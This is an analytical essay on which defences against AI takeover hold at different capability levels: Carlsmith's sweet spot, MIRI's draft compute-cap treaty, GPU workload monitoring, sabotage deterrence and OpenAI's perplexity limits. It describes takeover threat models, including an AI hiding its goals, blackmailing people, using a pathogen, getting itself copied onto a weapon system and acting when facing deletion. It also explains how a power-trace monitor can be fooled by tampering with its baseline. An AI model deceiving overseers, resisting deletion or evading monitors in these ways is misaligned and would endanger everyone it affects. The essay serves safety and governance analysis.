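# Which defences against AI risk remain viable at different levels of AI capability

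## The three classes of defence and the takeover threshold

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems permanently remove humanity's ability to decide its own future. The AI might be misaligned, pursuing goals its developers and operators did not intend, or it might be faithfully serving an owner who wants to rule. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many defences, including limits on computing power, screening of DNA orders, repairs to vulnerable software, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

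Some defences, such as a treaty backed by inspectors, need no AI. Others need AI that is useful but too weak to take over the world, and a few need AI that could take over but reliably does not. The amount of AI a defence uses does not determine how capable an attacker it can withstand.

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) describe two ways an AI takeover might happen. In the slow version, an AI hides its goals and makes itself useful for long enough that companies, and perhaps armed forces, come to depend on it. Once it controls factories or robots, it launches a single attack, possibly with a tailored pathogen, and disables military command at the same time. In the fast version, which they call a "blitz", the AI may be superhuman at only a few things, such as hacking. It attacks during development or shortly afterwards by exploiting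 existing weaknesses in power grids and banks and by blackmailing people. Nothing like either scenario has happened, and Barten and Martin acknowledge that both rest on extrapolation and thought experiment.

### Sorting defences by the AI they need

Their classification crosses the timing of a defence with the AI it requires. Timing means before or after deployment, and deployment here has a narrow sense: the moment an agentic AI that is unaligned or adversarial first tries to achieve some goal. A company could sell a misaligned model for months before it "deploys" in this sense, and a model that sabotages its own testing inside the lab has deployed already. (The essay is not quite consistent about this. The blitz carries the label "pre-deployment" because it starts in the lab, yet under the definition an attack is exactly what ends the pre-deployment period.)

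The AI requirement takes three values: no AI, below-takeover AI, and takeover-level AI. Takeover-level AI could disempower humanity if it tried, given the defences in place at the time. Below-takeover AI would fail if it tried, whatever its goals. Otto and SammyDMartin require only takeover-level AI to be reliably intent-aligned, meaning that it reliably tries to do what its operators want. This is because a takeover-level AI with bad goals is the danger the defence exists to stop, while a below-takeover AI with bad goals can spoil the work its operators give it but cannot take over.

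An intent-aligned AI helps its operators even when their aims are bad, including seizing power. The essay predicts that some owners will try to seize power, because some writers already defend an AI-run society as better than the present one or as unavoidable.

Crossing the two timings with the three requirements gives six cells.

| AI the defence needs | Before a dangerous AI first acts | After it first acts |
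|---|---|---|
| None | DNA suppliers screen orders for the parts of a pathogen (their example) | Engineers cut the power to a data centre where a rogue AI is running (added example) |
| Below takeover level | AI tools find and repair software flaws before an attacker can use them (added example) | AI speeds up vaccine design during an engineered outbreak (their example and timing; the AI level is an addition) |
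| Takeover level, intent-aligned | An aligned AI works out how to align its more capable successor (added example) | An aligned AI fights a hostile AI of similar strength (their example) |

A rogue AI, in the top right cell, is an AI operating outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. The pre-deployment column leaves out several measures that Otto and SammyDMartin also put in that category: a conditional AI safety treaty, the European Union's AI Act, the Californian safety bill SB-1047, and AI companies' voluntary tests of their own models.

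Many defences fit more than one class. People can look for a rogue AI by reading server logs, weaker AIs can read the same logs faster, and an aligned AI of takeover strength would presumably do it best. It makes sense to classify such a defence by the weakest AI that can do the task well enough, though the task gets harder as the opposing AI becomes more capable.

### What a defence needs and what it withstands

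That caveat is the reason to separate the AI requirement, which is the kind of AI a defence needs in order to work, from the threat level, which is the level of AI capability the defence can withstand. The table records only the requirement, and a reader going down the rows may assume that the threat level rises with it.

A defence can have a low requirement even when the threat level is high. For example, a law that forbids a company to train a certain model needs legislators, officials and courts, but no AI, so its requirement is as low as possible. The law works even at the highest threat level, where the model would have been a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, because a model that is never trained cannot resist.

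Legal defences depend on political support. Otto and SammyDMartin think governments could block AI projects fairly easily today if they had that support, and that they lack it mostly because too few people know of the problem. They also think aligned takeover-level AI would not change this, because a government with political support can already block a project, while blocking one without that support is illegal and an aligned AI has to follow the law that binds its operators. A law also can't stop a model that is already running or a developer beyond its reach.

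The opposite pairing, a high requirement with a low threat level, is equally possible. Even if a powerful aligned AI perfectly guarded every computer network in the world, a hostile AI that could get its way by persuading people or making a pathogen would bypass it. Otto and SammyDMartin's "single domain theorem" is that the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in even one domain that suffices for takeover. In their example, an AI escapes its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a system that controls a weapon of mass destruction, fires once, and threatens to fire again. Defences that do not break this chain at some point do not help, however good they are.

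Calling this a "theorem" overstates it, because if a domain suffices for takeover, losing it means losing everything by definition. The hard question is which domains suffice, and the essay offers only a plausible candidate, an extremely deadly bioweapon. The point still weakens the popular "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect layers add up to a sound defence because their holes rarely line up, since layers add up only if they block the same path.

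### A threshold that moves with the defences

Whether an AI is at takeover level depends on the defences it faces as well as its capability. For example, a model's only realistic route to power might be a pandemic, where it can design a pathogen, find someone to make it, and bargain with the survivors. That model is at takeover level if DNA screening is lax and masks are scarce, but below it if screening is strict, protective equipment is plentiful and vaccines can be produced quickly.

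The threshold can also fall. This is largely what happens in the slow takeover story, where each factory, payment system or weapon that people hand over to an AI reduces the capability it would need to take over. A model could therefore reach the threshold without becoming more capable.

Some comforting statements, such as "We can stop any AI that is below takeover level", are true by definition and therefore empty. As Otto and SammyDMartin make clear, people can stop an AI before a takeover and nobody can afterwards, because that is how takeover is defined. The more useful questions are where the threshold lies and which way it is moving. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest that aligned AI might postpone the point of takeover or remove it altogether, by strengthening defences in general or by acting against a particular attacker.

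Where the line lies depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same resources or technology. Otto and SammyDMartin estimate this balance for several domains. They rate biology as strongly favouring the attacker at present and computer security as moderately favouring the attacker. They think the balance in physical defence depends on context, and they are unsure about persuasion and competition for economic resources. They call these estimates speculative, which seems right. Even in computer security, where attackers and defenders have decades of experience, there are arguments on both sides. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews the literature and collects nine arguments for an attacker advantage and nine for a defender advantage. These counts don't measure how strong the arguments are, but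 they are a reason not to treat either side's advantage as obvious. Lohn expects some of AI's largest and earliest effects to be in computer security, so the answer may become clear there first.

An AI below the takeover threshold could still attack, lose, and do great damage in the process. Otto and SammyDMartin give several reasons why even a clever AI might not wait until it was sure of winning. An AI that expects its developer to delete it has little to lose from an attempt that will probably fail. It might also want something smaller than the whole world, or misjudge its chances. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that a model facing replacement within months may be unable to wait for certainty and may have to act on its first chance of winning, however slim.

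### Carlsmith's sweet spot

If AI can help build better defences, and better defences raise the threshold, then the most useful AI may be the most capable one that still falls short of the threshold. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at the AI company Anthropic, develops this idea in his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*.

The essay uses a toy model in which every AI developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or released, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or release safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith names three "security factors" that help. Safety progress extends the range. Through risk evaluation, the developer estimates how close the frontier is to the range's limit. Capability restraint limits further advances when the frontier gets too close.

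AI labour could strengthen all three classes of defence. It could prove that code is secure, forecast risks, help rival states verify an agreement, or do research on alignment. AI labour will also speed up the development of more capable AI, so a feedback loop that improves capabilities competes with one that improves safety. If AI labour goes only into the capability loop, Carlsmith expects disaster, at least where alignment is fairly hard and developers show little restraint.

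The "sweet spot" is the zone where AI is capable enough to improve the security factors radically, but where any attempt it made to disempower humanity would have at most a trivial chance of success, given people's countermeasures. Different tasks may have different sweet spots. Helping states reach an agreement, for instance, might require less capable AI than alignment research does.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of making an AI safe. Motivation control shapes what the AI wants to do, through honesty training or any other attempt to give it safe goals. Option control limits what it can do. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, September 2025) notes that an AI's options depend on both its capabilities and its surroundings. Besides confining the AI, developers can therefore withhold a dangerous skill, secure the lab's own computers, or make the wider world harder to attack.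 They can also improve what the AI gets if it cooperates, so that rebellion becomes the worse choice by the AI's own standards.

Inside the sweet spot, preventing takeover depends on option control, which ensures that the AI cannot succeed, whatever it wants. Carlsmith calls the region past the upper edge the "spicy zone", where AIs are able to disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. In the classification, this is the move from below-takeover to takeover-level AI, and it makes intent alignment necessary rather than just helpful.

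The danger in that zone grows as the AI has more and easier paths to power, and as fewer AIs have to cooperate to take them. An AI with a single difficult path might hold back because of one scruple, or because the power is not worth the risk. If it has a hundred easy paths, some will violate none of its scruples, and even a mild desire for power may be enough for it to take one.

Better countermeasures widen the sweet spot, and AI can help to build them. But Carlsmith doubts that option control alone could extend it to superintelligence, because a superintelligence could use strategies that no human would have anticipated or would recognise as an attack in progress. Blocking such strategies probably takes superhuman help. That help might come from many weaker or narrower systems working together under human direction, but Carlsmith considers it very risky to depend on AIs that might side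 with the attacker. He concludes that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, people will probably also need a mature science of motivation control.

Carlsmith cautiously suggests that if the world can slow AI development by only a limited amount, it might do best to slow down inside the sweet spot, where each month of delay achieves more because capable AI is working on safety. But the amount may not be fixed, since slowing down early could give governments and companies practice and make it easier to slow down later. A plan to race ahead and slow down at the last moment also gives people reason to suspect that nobody will slow down.

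Carlsmith also gives three ways the sweet spot might fail to help. First, it might not exist, because AI may already be able to take over by the time it can greatly improve safety. Second, developers might pass through it too quickly to use it, depending on how wide it is, how fast AI progresses and whether anyone can slow down. Third, people might have enough time but still fail to get the useful work out of the AI, a worry that overlaps with the broader objections to AI-run safety research. A footnote adds that people may not be able to tell when they are in the sweet spot. Because the takeover threshold moves, they would have to judge both what the AI can do and what the world's defences can stop, without ever testing whether the AI could take over.

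### Whether capability is one quantity

The terms frontier, range and zone all treat capability as a single quantity that increases. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called this an obvious oversimplification, but a reasonable one for a toy model as long as readers remember that it is one. His main objection to the framework was a different one.

His main complaint was that the essay sorts the worries people currently voice about using AI for safety, when it should sort the ways such work could go wrong. He argued that patterns in a debate mostly reflect social dynamics and are only loosely connected to how future AIs will behave. He thought this problem was worst in the list of objections at the end of the essay.

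He also found the term "safety range" ambiguous. It could mean the most capable AI a company could release safely if it did everything right, which in his view no company of more than about ten people has ever managed in a new field. It could mean the most capable AI it could release safely given how well its staff really coordinate. Or it could mean the most capable AI it could aim for in practice without getting everyone killed. These three levels may be far apart. The security factors also made it unclear whose frontier and range were meant. Humanity's survival depends on every developer's, so a diagram of one careful company leaves out much of the danger. Treating the frontier and the range separately would make sense if most interventions changed only one of them, but he thought that was false.

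Carlsmith granted that the essay might lean too heavily on the existing debate, and asked which substantive considerations it had missed. He said the preceding essay in the series already covered much of the rest of the criticism, since it discusses developers with different frontiers and ranges and lists the simplifications in a footnote. He had tried more complicated schemes and decided against them. A frontier and a range seemed a natural way to show that the ability to make AI safe has to keep up with the risk, which grows as AI becomes more capable.

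The preceding essay had already conceded that capability is not a single quantity. In it, Carlsmith calls capability "extremely multi-dimensional" and says the model carries over easily, with developers staying out of the unsafe regions of a many-dimensional space instead of staying below a line. This works for the toy model, which needs only a boundary between safe and unsafe, but it makes defences harder to rank by the AI they can withstand, because a defence pushes the boundary back in some directions but not others. DNA screening, for example, raises the takeover threshold for an AI whose strength is biology but not for one whose strength is hacking. Two models with the same average ability can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so "withstands AI up to such a level" is shorthand for a claim about particular abilities.

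The sweet spot also depends on this unevenness. It would be wide for an AI that is excellent at alignment research but poor at hacking, planning and persuasion, and could disappear for an AI with the opposite strengths. Carlsmith expects AIs short of superintelligence to have uneven abilities. He notes that this also makes option control harder, because a system that is roughly human-level overall may still find a few strategies that people cannot detect.

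By early 2026 the emphasis had shifted to which capabilities a system has. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith warns that treating capability as one-dimensional can mislead people about which systems to restrain and which to permit. Systems that are narrow, less agentic or have short-term goals might provide many of the same benefits with less danger, though Carlsmith suspects the trade-offs will be worse than the keenest advocates of such "tool AI" hope. Even so, a developer who can choose which abilities to build has some influence over where the takeover threshold falls, as well as over how fast to approach it.

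## A treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI

Governments could keep AI below the takeover threshold by forbidding the training that would take it there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, contains a draft treaty that would do this. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can build it safely. Existing models would stay in use.

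The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so in practice it concerns takeover-level AI, whether or not that AI outperforms people at everything. Limits on capability, like those OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026, would fit this danger more closely, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. Computing power is a cruder measure, but a developer can estimate it, and an inspector can check it, before training begins.

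### The limits on training and chips

The draft measures training runs in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. States would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without it. They would also ban post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. The draft needs this rule because dozens of existing models used more than 10^24 FLOP, and some are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Nobody can recall the open-weight models, but states can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

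These caps are low. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used roughly four times as much computing power. A commenter on MIRI's explanation pointed out that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the riskiest general models at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. MIRI's team replied that they had started from safety and given less weight to what regulators would accept.

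To get permission for a training run, a developer would submit its code, data and estimated FLOP to an international inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, so a new algorithm in the code would be evidence of illegal research. The inspectorate could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model looked dangerous.

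The treaty can work only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft counts chips in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Within 120 days, each state would have to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. States would look for undeclared clusters through sales records, electricity use, interviews with data-centre technicians, whistleblowers and spies.

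Scher and colleagues think this is easy for sites with 100,000 chips and probably for those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect it to be quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes in its explanation of the thresholds that a limit of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The authors chose 16 partly because lower limits would be even harder to enforce. They call it plausibly sufficient when combined with a ban on research, but say the inspectorate might have to lower it, for example to eight.

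New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

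At a declared site, inspectors have to tell training from inference (running a finished model). They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off while inspectors confirmed that they stayed off. This needs no new technology, but the operator would lose all the income from running existing models.

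*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such plans. It lists on-site inspectors in seven of them, but only one plan gathers the chips into monitored facilities.

Detecting hidden training became easier in 2026. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The chip's operator controls the software but cannot touch the probe. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to current drawn during permitted work, such as idling and generating text. The resulting monitor raises an alarm when the current stops resembling that work, so it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson then hid bursts of training, lasting five seconds to four minutes, inside ordinary inference. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that counted in the test, with a median delay of three seconds, and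 raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier detectors, which learned from labelled examples of training, had caught as little as 43% of the training hidden by one disguise that was new to them.

The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work that sets its alarm level, because the operator can tamper with it. When training made up about 5% of that recording, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. Testing the monitor with undisguised training did not reveal the problem, because it still caught almost all of that. Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, and did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the monitor. The experiment is good evidence that the signal exists, but weaker evidence about whether a hostile government could hide training across thousands of chips.

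Other methods are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster for later checks, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to locate a chip by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Governments could test this on today's export controls before a treaty depended on it. A chip with a sealed area that even its owner cannot read could also prove what it had run without revealing the code, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as still needing research for AI chips.

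### What sixteen unmonitored chips could do

Below the 16-chip limit, owners would be trusted to comply. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. Sixteen of them running at 40% of that speed would perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second, or 2 × 10^23 in a year. Scher and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that the owner doubles the chips' maximum speed by using less precise numbers and runs them at 50% of that maximum.

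| Limit in the draft | Time to reach it at 40% utilisation | Time on the draft's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (permission needed) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (ban on post-training) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban on training) | 5 years | 2 years |

In a year, a single small cluster could therefore reach 20 times the monitoring threshold but only a fifth of the limit set by the main ban. The ban would probably deter owners of such clusters, because few people would wait five years for a model that would be outdated before it was finished. An owner could still cross the monitoring threshold in under three weeks without any inspector noticing.

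The post-training limit looks weakest. In one year, a small cluster could do twice the permitted amount of post-training on an open-weight model already trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. Five such clusters working together could also reach the main ban's threshold within a year. Under the draft, chips that share a task over a network count as one cluster, so this collaboration would be illegal, but someone would still have to discover that the clusters were connected.

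### How a cap loses its force

A cap holds capability down only while a given amount of computing buys the same capability, and it buys more each year as researchers improve algorithms and data. Suppose the computing needed for some capability falls by a factor g every year. After t years, one operation achieves what g^t operations achieved at the start. A run at the cap then matches the original frontier when C_cap × g^t = C_frontier, which gives:

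t = ln(C_frontier / C_cap) / ln(g)

A reasonable round figure for frontier training runs is 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap of 10^24. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), although Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of its models that year used less.

The best recent estimate of g, the factor by which the computing needed for a fixed capability falls each year, is about 6, but it is very uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability equals k × ln(F) + b, where F is its training FLOP and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable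 models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Ho and colleagues based their estimate of k on three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. One family implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they looked instead at the models with the best algorithms, regardless of size, their central estimate rose to 9. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of 3, and Barnett (2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window*.

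| Yearly factor g | Years until a 10^24 run matches a 10^26 run | Years until a 2 × 10^23 run matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The last column covers 16 unmonitored H100s running for a year. At g = 6, they could match the original frontier in three and a half years, plus the year needed for the training run.

The formula assumes that g is constant over time and across run sizes. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether it depends on scale, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to think it does. An earlier study estimated a decade of algorithmic progress at a factor of 22,000, but the gain may have been only a factor of about 20 for small runs of 10^16 FLOP. If progress helps small runs less, a capped run would take longer to catch up.

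The formula also counts only training. Many recent models do better when they run for longer on each problem, which a training cap does not restrict, so the cap could become ineffective sooner. The formula assumes that research continues as before, but a treaty would prevent researchers from running the large experiments they use to test ideas.

A delay before the treaty takes effect could also erode much of its safety margin. MIRI's team imagined it starting one to two years after they wrote it. After two years at g = 6, a run of 10^24 FLOP could do what took 3.6 × 10^25 in 2025, which is above the threshold that European law used to define the riskiest general models.

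The inspectorate could lower the cap each year to compensate. But it would also have to lower the limit on the size of unmonitored clusters, which would fall from 16 H100s to less than one in about a year and a half at g = 6, or two and a half years at g = 3. Home computers are only three to ten times weaker than an H100, so the limit would reach them next. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

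### Why the draft also restricts research

If the cap cannot keep falling, g must fall instead. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training spread across many sites, which would make secret projects easier to hide. Narrow research, for example on medical diagnosis, stays legal. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and accept them only because, under a limit on computing power alone, research could still make AI more capable.

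Checking research is harder than checking chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by the draft's lead author, lists 28 possible methods, including interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, auditors inside companies and AI that reads a company's code for signs of banned work. The main difficulty is that many ideas need little hardware. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips to develop, and the draft lets people own twice that much unmonitored.

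Several things make the research ban easier to enforce. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger and more visible clusters to find out which are worth using. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. Most of them want to work legally, and Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, ln(g) would fall to a tenth, and the 2.6 years at g = 6 would become about 26. Scher calls the guess speculative, and progress might not slow in proportion to effort. Still, the research ban probably does more to prolong the treaty's life than the exact level of the cap.

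AI that can do research would weaken this defence, because anyone can copy such a system, and a small one running on home hardware is much harder to find than a human expert. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect.

### Why the treaty might suffice today but not later

Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it today. That judgement depends on two assumptions, which MIRI describes as a gamble. The first is that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms that exist when the treaty begins. The second is that nobody can do it with 10^22 FLOP even after some illegal research. A commenter thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough. One H100 can perform that much computation in little more than a day, so no inspectorate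 could enforce the ban if the commenter is right.

The plan also assumes that existing models are safe to leave running. The August 2025 draft reported no clear sign that those models could do much to advance superintelligence through inference alone. That assumption has quickly become less plausible, given Scher's own expectations about automated research.

Containing a dangerous model would be much harder than preventing its training. As Barnett explains, a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a few chips can run it. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a government deleted every copy, it could not prove this to its rivals. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference on small clusters everywhere.

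Barnett also sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. A state that refuses inspections may later accept them, and engineers can repair a monitoring system that someone has fooled. Chips that have spread to many hidden sites are difficult to recover. Algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo, since nobody can erase the world's knowledge of an algorithm. This gives governments a reason to track chips early, even if they have not decided to stop AI development, because tracking costs little and preserves the option of stopping later.

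### Objections to the treaty

The most obvious objection is that governments will not sign. Scher and colleagues agree that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign yet, but expect this to change if their leaders come to understand the danger. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that an alarming accident or public pressure could bring rapid action. Meanwhile, the two countries could take smaller steps, such as tracking chips at home, warning each other of large training runs and testing inspection methods together. These steps are a sensible but slow way to build trust, and each year they take weakens the cap by another factor of g.

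Countries that don't join the treaty could race ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, not enforced elsewhere, would gain perhaps two years. Their draft treaty therefore denies AI chips to non-members. It permits sanctions against anyone who tries to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing would not need every country to join.

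A state could also join, keep its chips and later break away. Members must give a year's notice before leaving, but a state willing to cheat might not wait. Destroying the world's AI chips and factories would be safer, since rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Because of the cost, the treaty instead relies on inspectors to notice in time if a state breaks away.

Other critics object that the treaty would let governments track researchers, watch training runs and gather chips in a few places, and that it would give the United States and China each a veto over the inspectorate. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, and propose narrow legal authority, shared control and transparency as safeguards. Their main reply is that having no treaty is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it.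 That argument will convince people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is distant will compare the treaty with life as it is now and find the surveillance much harder to justify.

Under the treaty, the world would also give up any benefits that more capable AI could have brought to medicine, science and the economy. The draft limits this loss by allowing existing models to stay in use and letting the inspectorate license larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that the remaining loss would be substantial, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. Disagreement over the treaty is mostly about how likely extinction is and whether researchers could learn to align AI without a long pause.

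### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States that do not trust each other might still hold back for fear of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification is "toothless". They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one state control over the rest, or to escape everyone's control. If every state expects this, none has much reason to start such a project. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

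The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what a rival was building. Hackers or insiders could then quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, a state could openly attack the cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, since large data centres are easy to find and very expensive to put underground. To keep this deterrent stable, they want states to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and keep AI chips away from terrorists.

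Critics reply that rivals may not see a dangerous project in time, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a superintelligence, and an important new algorithm may leave no visible trace. A state could therefore act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war over a harmless project if it acts on suspicion. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, has a clear red line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

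Hendrycks and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They think spying on AI companies is easy, and that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging app Slack would expose most of them. The threat of sabotage also gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely only on spies. In future, an AI inspector could read a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was building a dangerous model, without revealing any secrets. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, still makes stability depend on "the right set of stabilizing measures".

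This answer brings deterrence closer to the treaty, because if sabotage is safe only when inspectors can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, both plans need the same verification technology. The MIRI draft already includes the threat of force, and its ban at 10^24 FLOP would supply the red line that Wildeford finds missing. One advantage of deterrence is that it can begin without any country signing an agreement. But it also depends on data centres being large and visible, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

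*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) offers a third proposal for a world in which countries don't trust each other. It recommends that the United States become more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons. That might make war less likely, but it would not slow AI development or stop anyone from training a takeover-level AI.

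### What the treaty needs, withstands and fails against

Like any ban on training, a treaty that caps computing power can work without help from AI, although AI too weak to take over could help enforce it by reading code and checking what chips do. The treaty can protect against AI of any capability, including superintelligence, but only until somebody trains the dangerous model. It fails if a major power refuses to take part, if someone hides enough chips, or if better algorithms make dangerous training possible on hardware that nobody monitors.

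## Company limits on capability that rise only when safeguards are shown

AI companies could limit their own models without waiting for a treaty. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, asked every leading developer to do so. Their OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

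Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies could raise the limits over time as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. In Carlsmith's terms, developers would hold the capability frontier still until the safety range had moved ahead of it. Altman and Brockman want the rules to be shared because a company that stops alone falls behind.

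### Measuring a model by how well it predicts text

A limit is useful only if a company can tell when it has reached that limit. The treaty would measure computing power, while OpenAI prefers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers call this stage pretraining. To measure perplexity, they show the model text it has not seen before and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens:

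perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average of −ln p is 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

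OpenAI publishes the logarithm of its models' perplexity, also called loss, measured on its internal code. The scores are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, under 0.8 for current models and 0.76 for a newer one, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1.

The idea of using perplexity for shared limits came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. Tests of particular skills soon go out of date because models master them, while perplexity has remained the same measure for years. Drops in perplexity have also come with new abilities. As KIberblick recounts, soon after OpenAI switched to the model that scored 0.76,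 solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027.

Pachocki expects more important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This uncertainty is a serious weakness in a safety limit, because a company that stopped at 0.70 would know that it had stopped before some jump in ability, but not whether it had stopped before building an AI that could take over.

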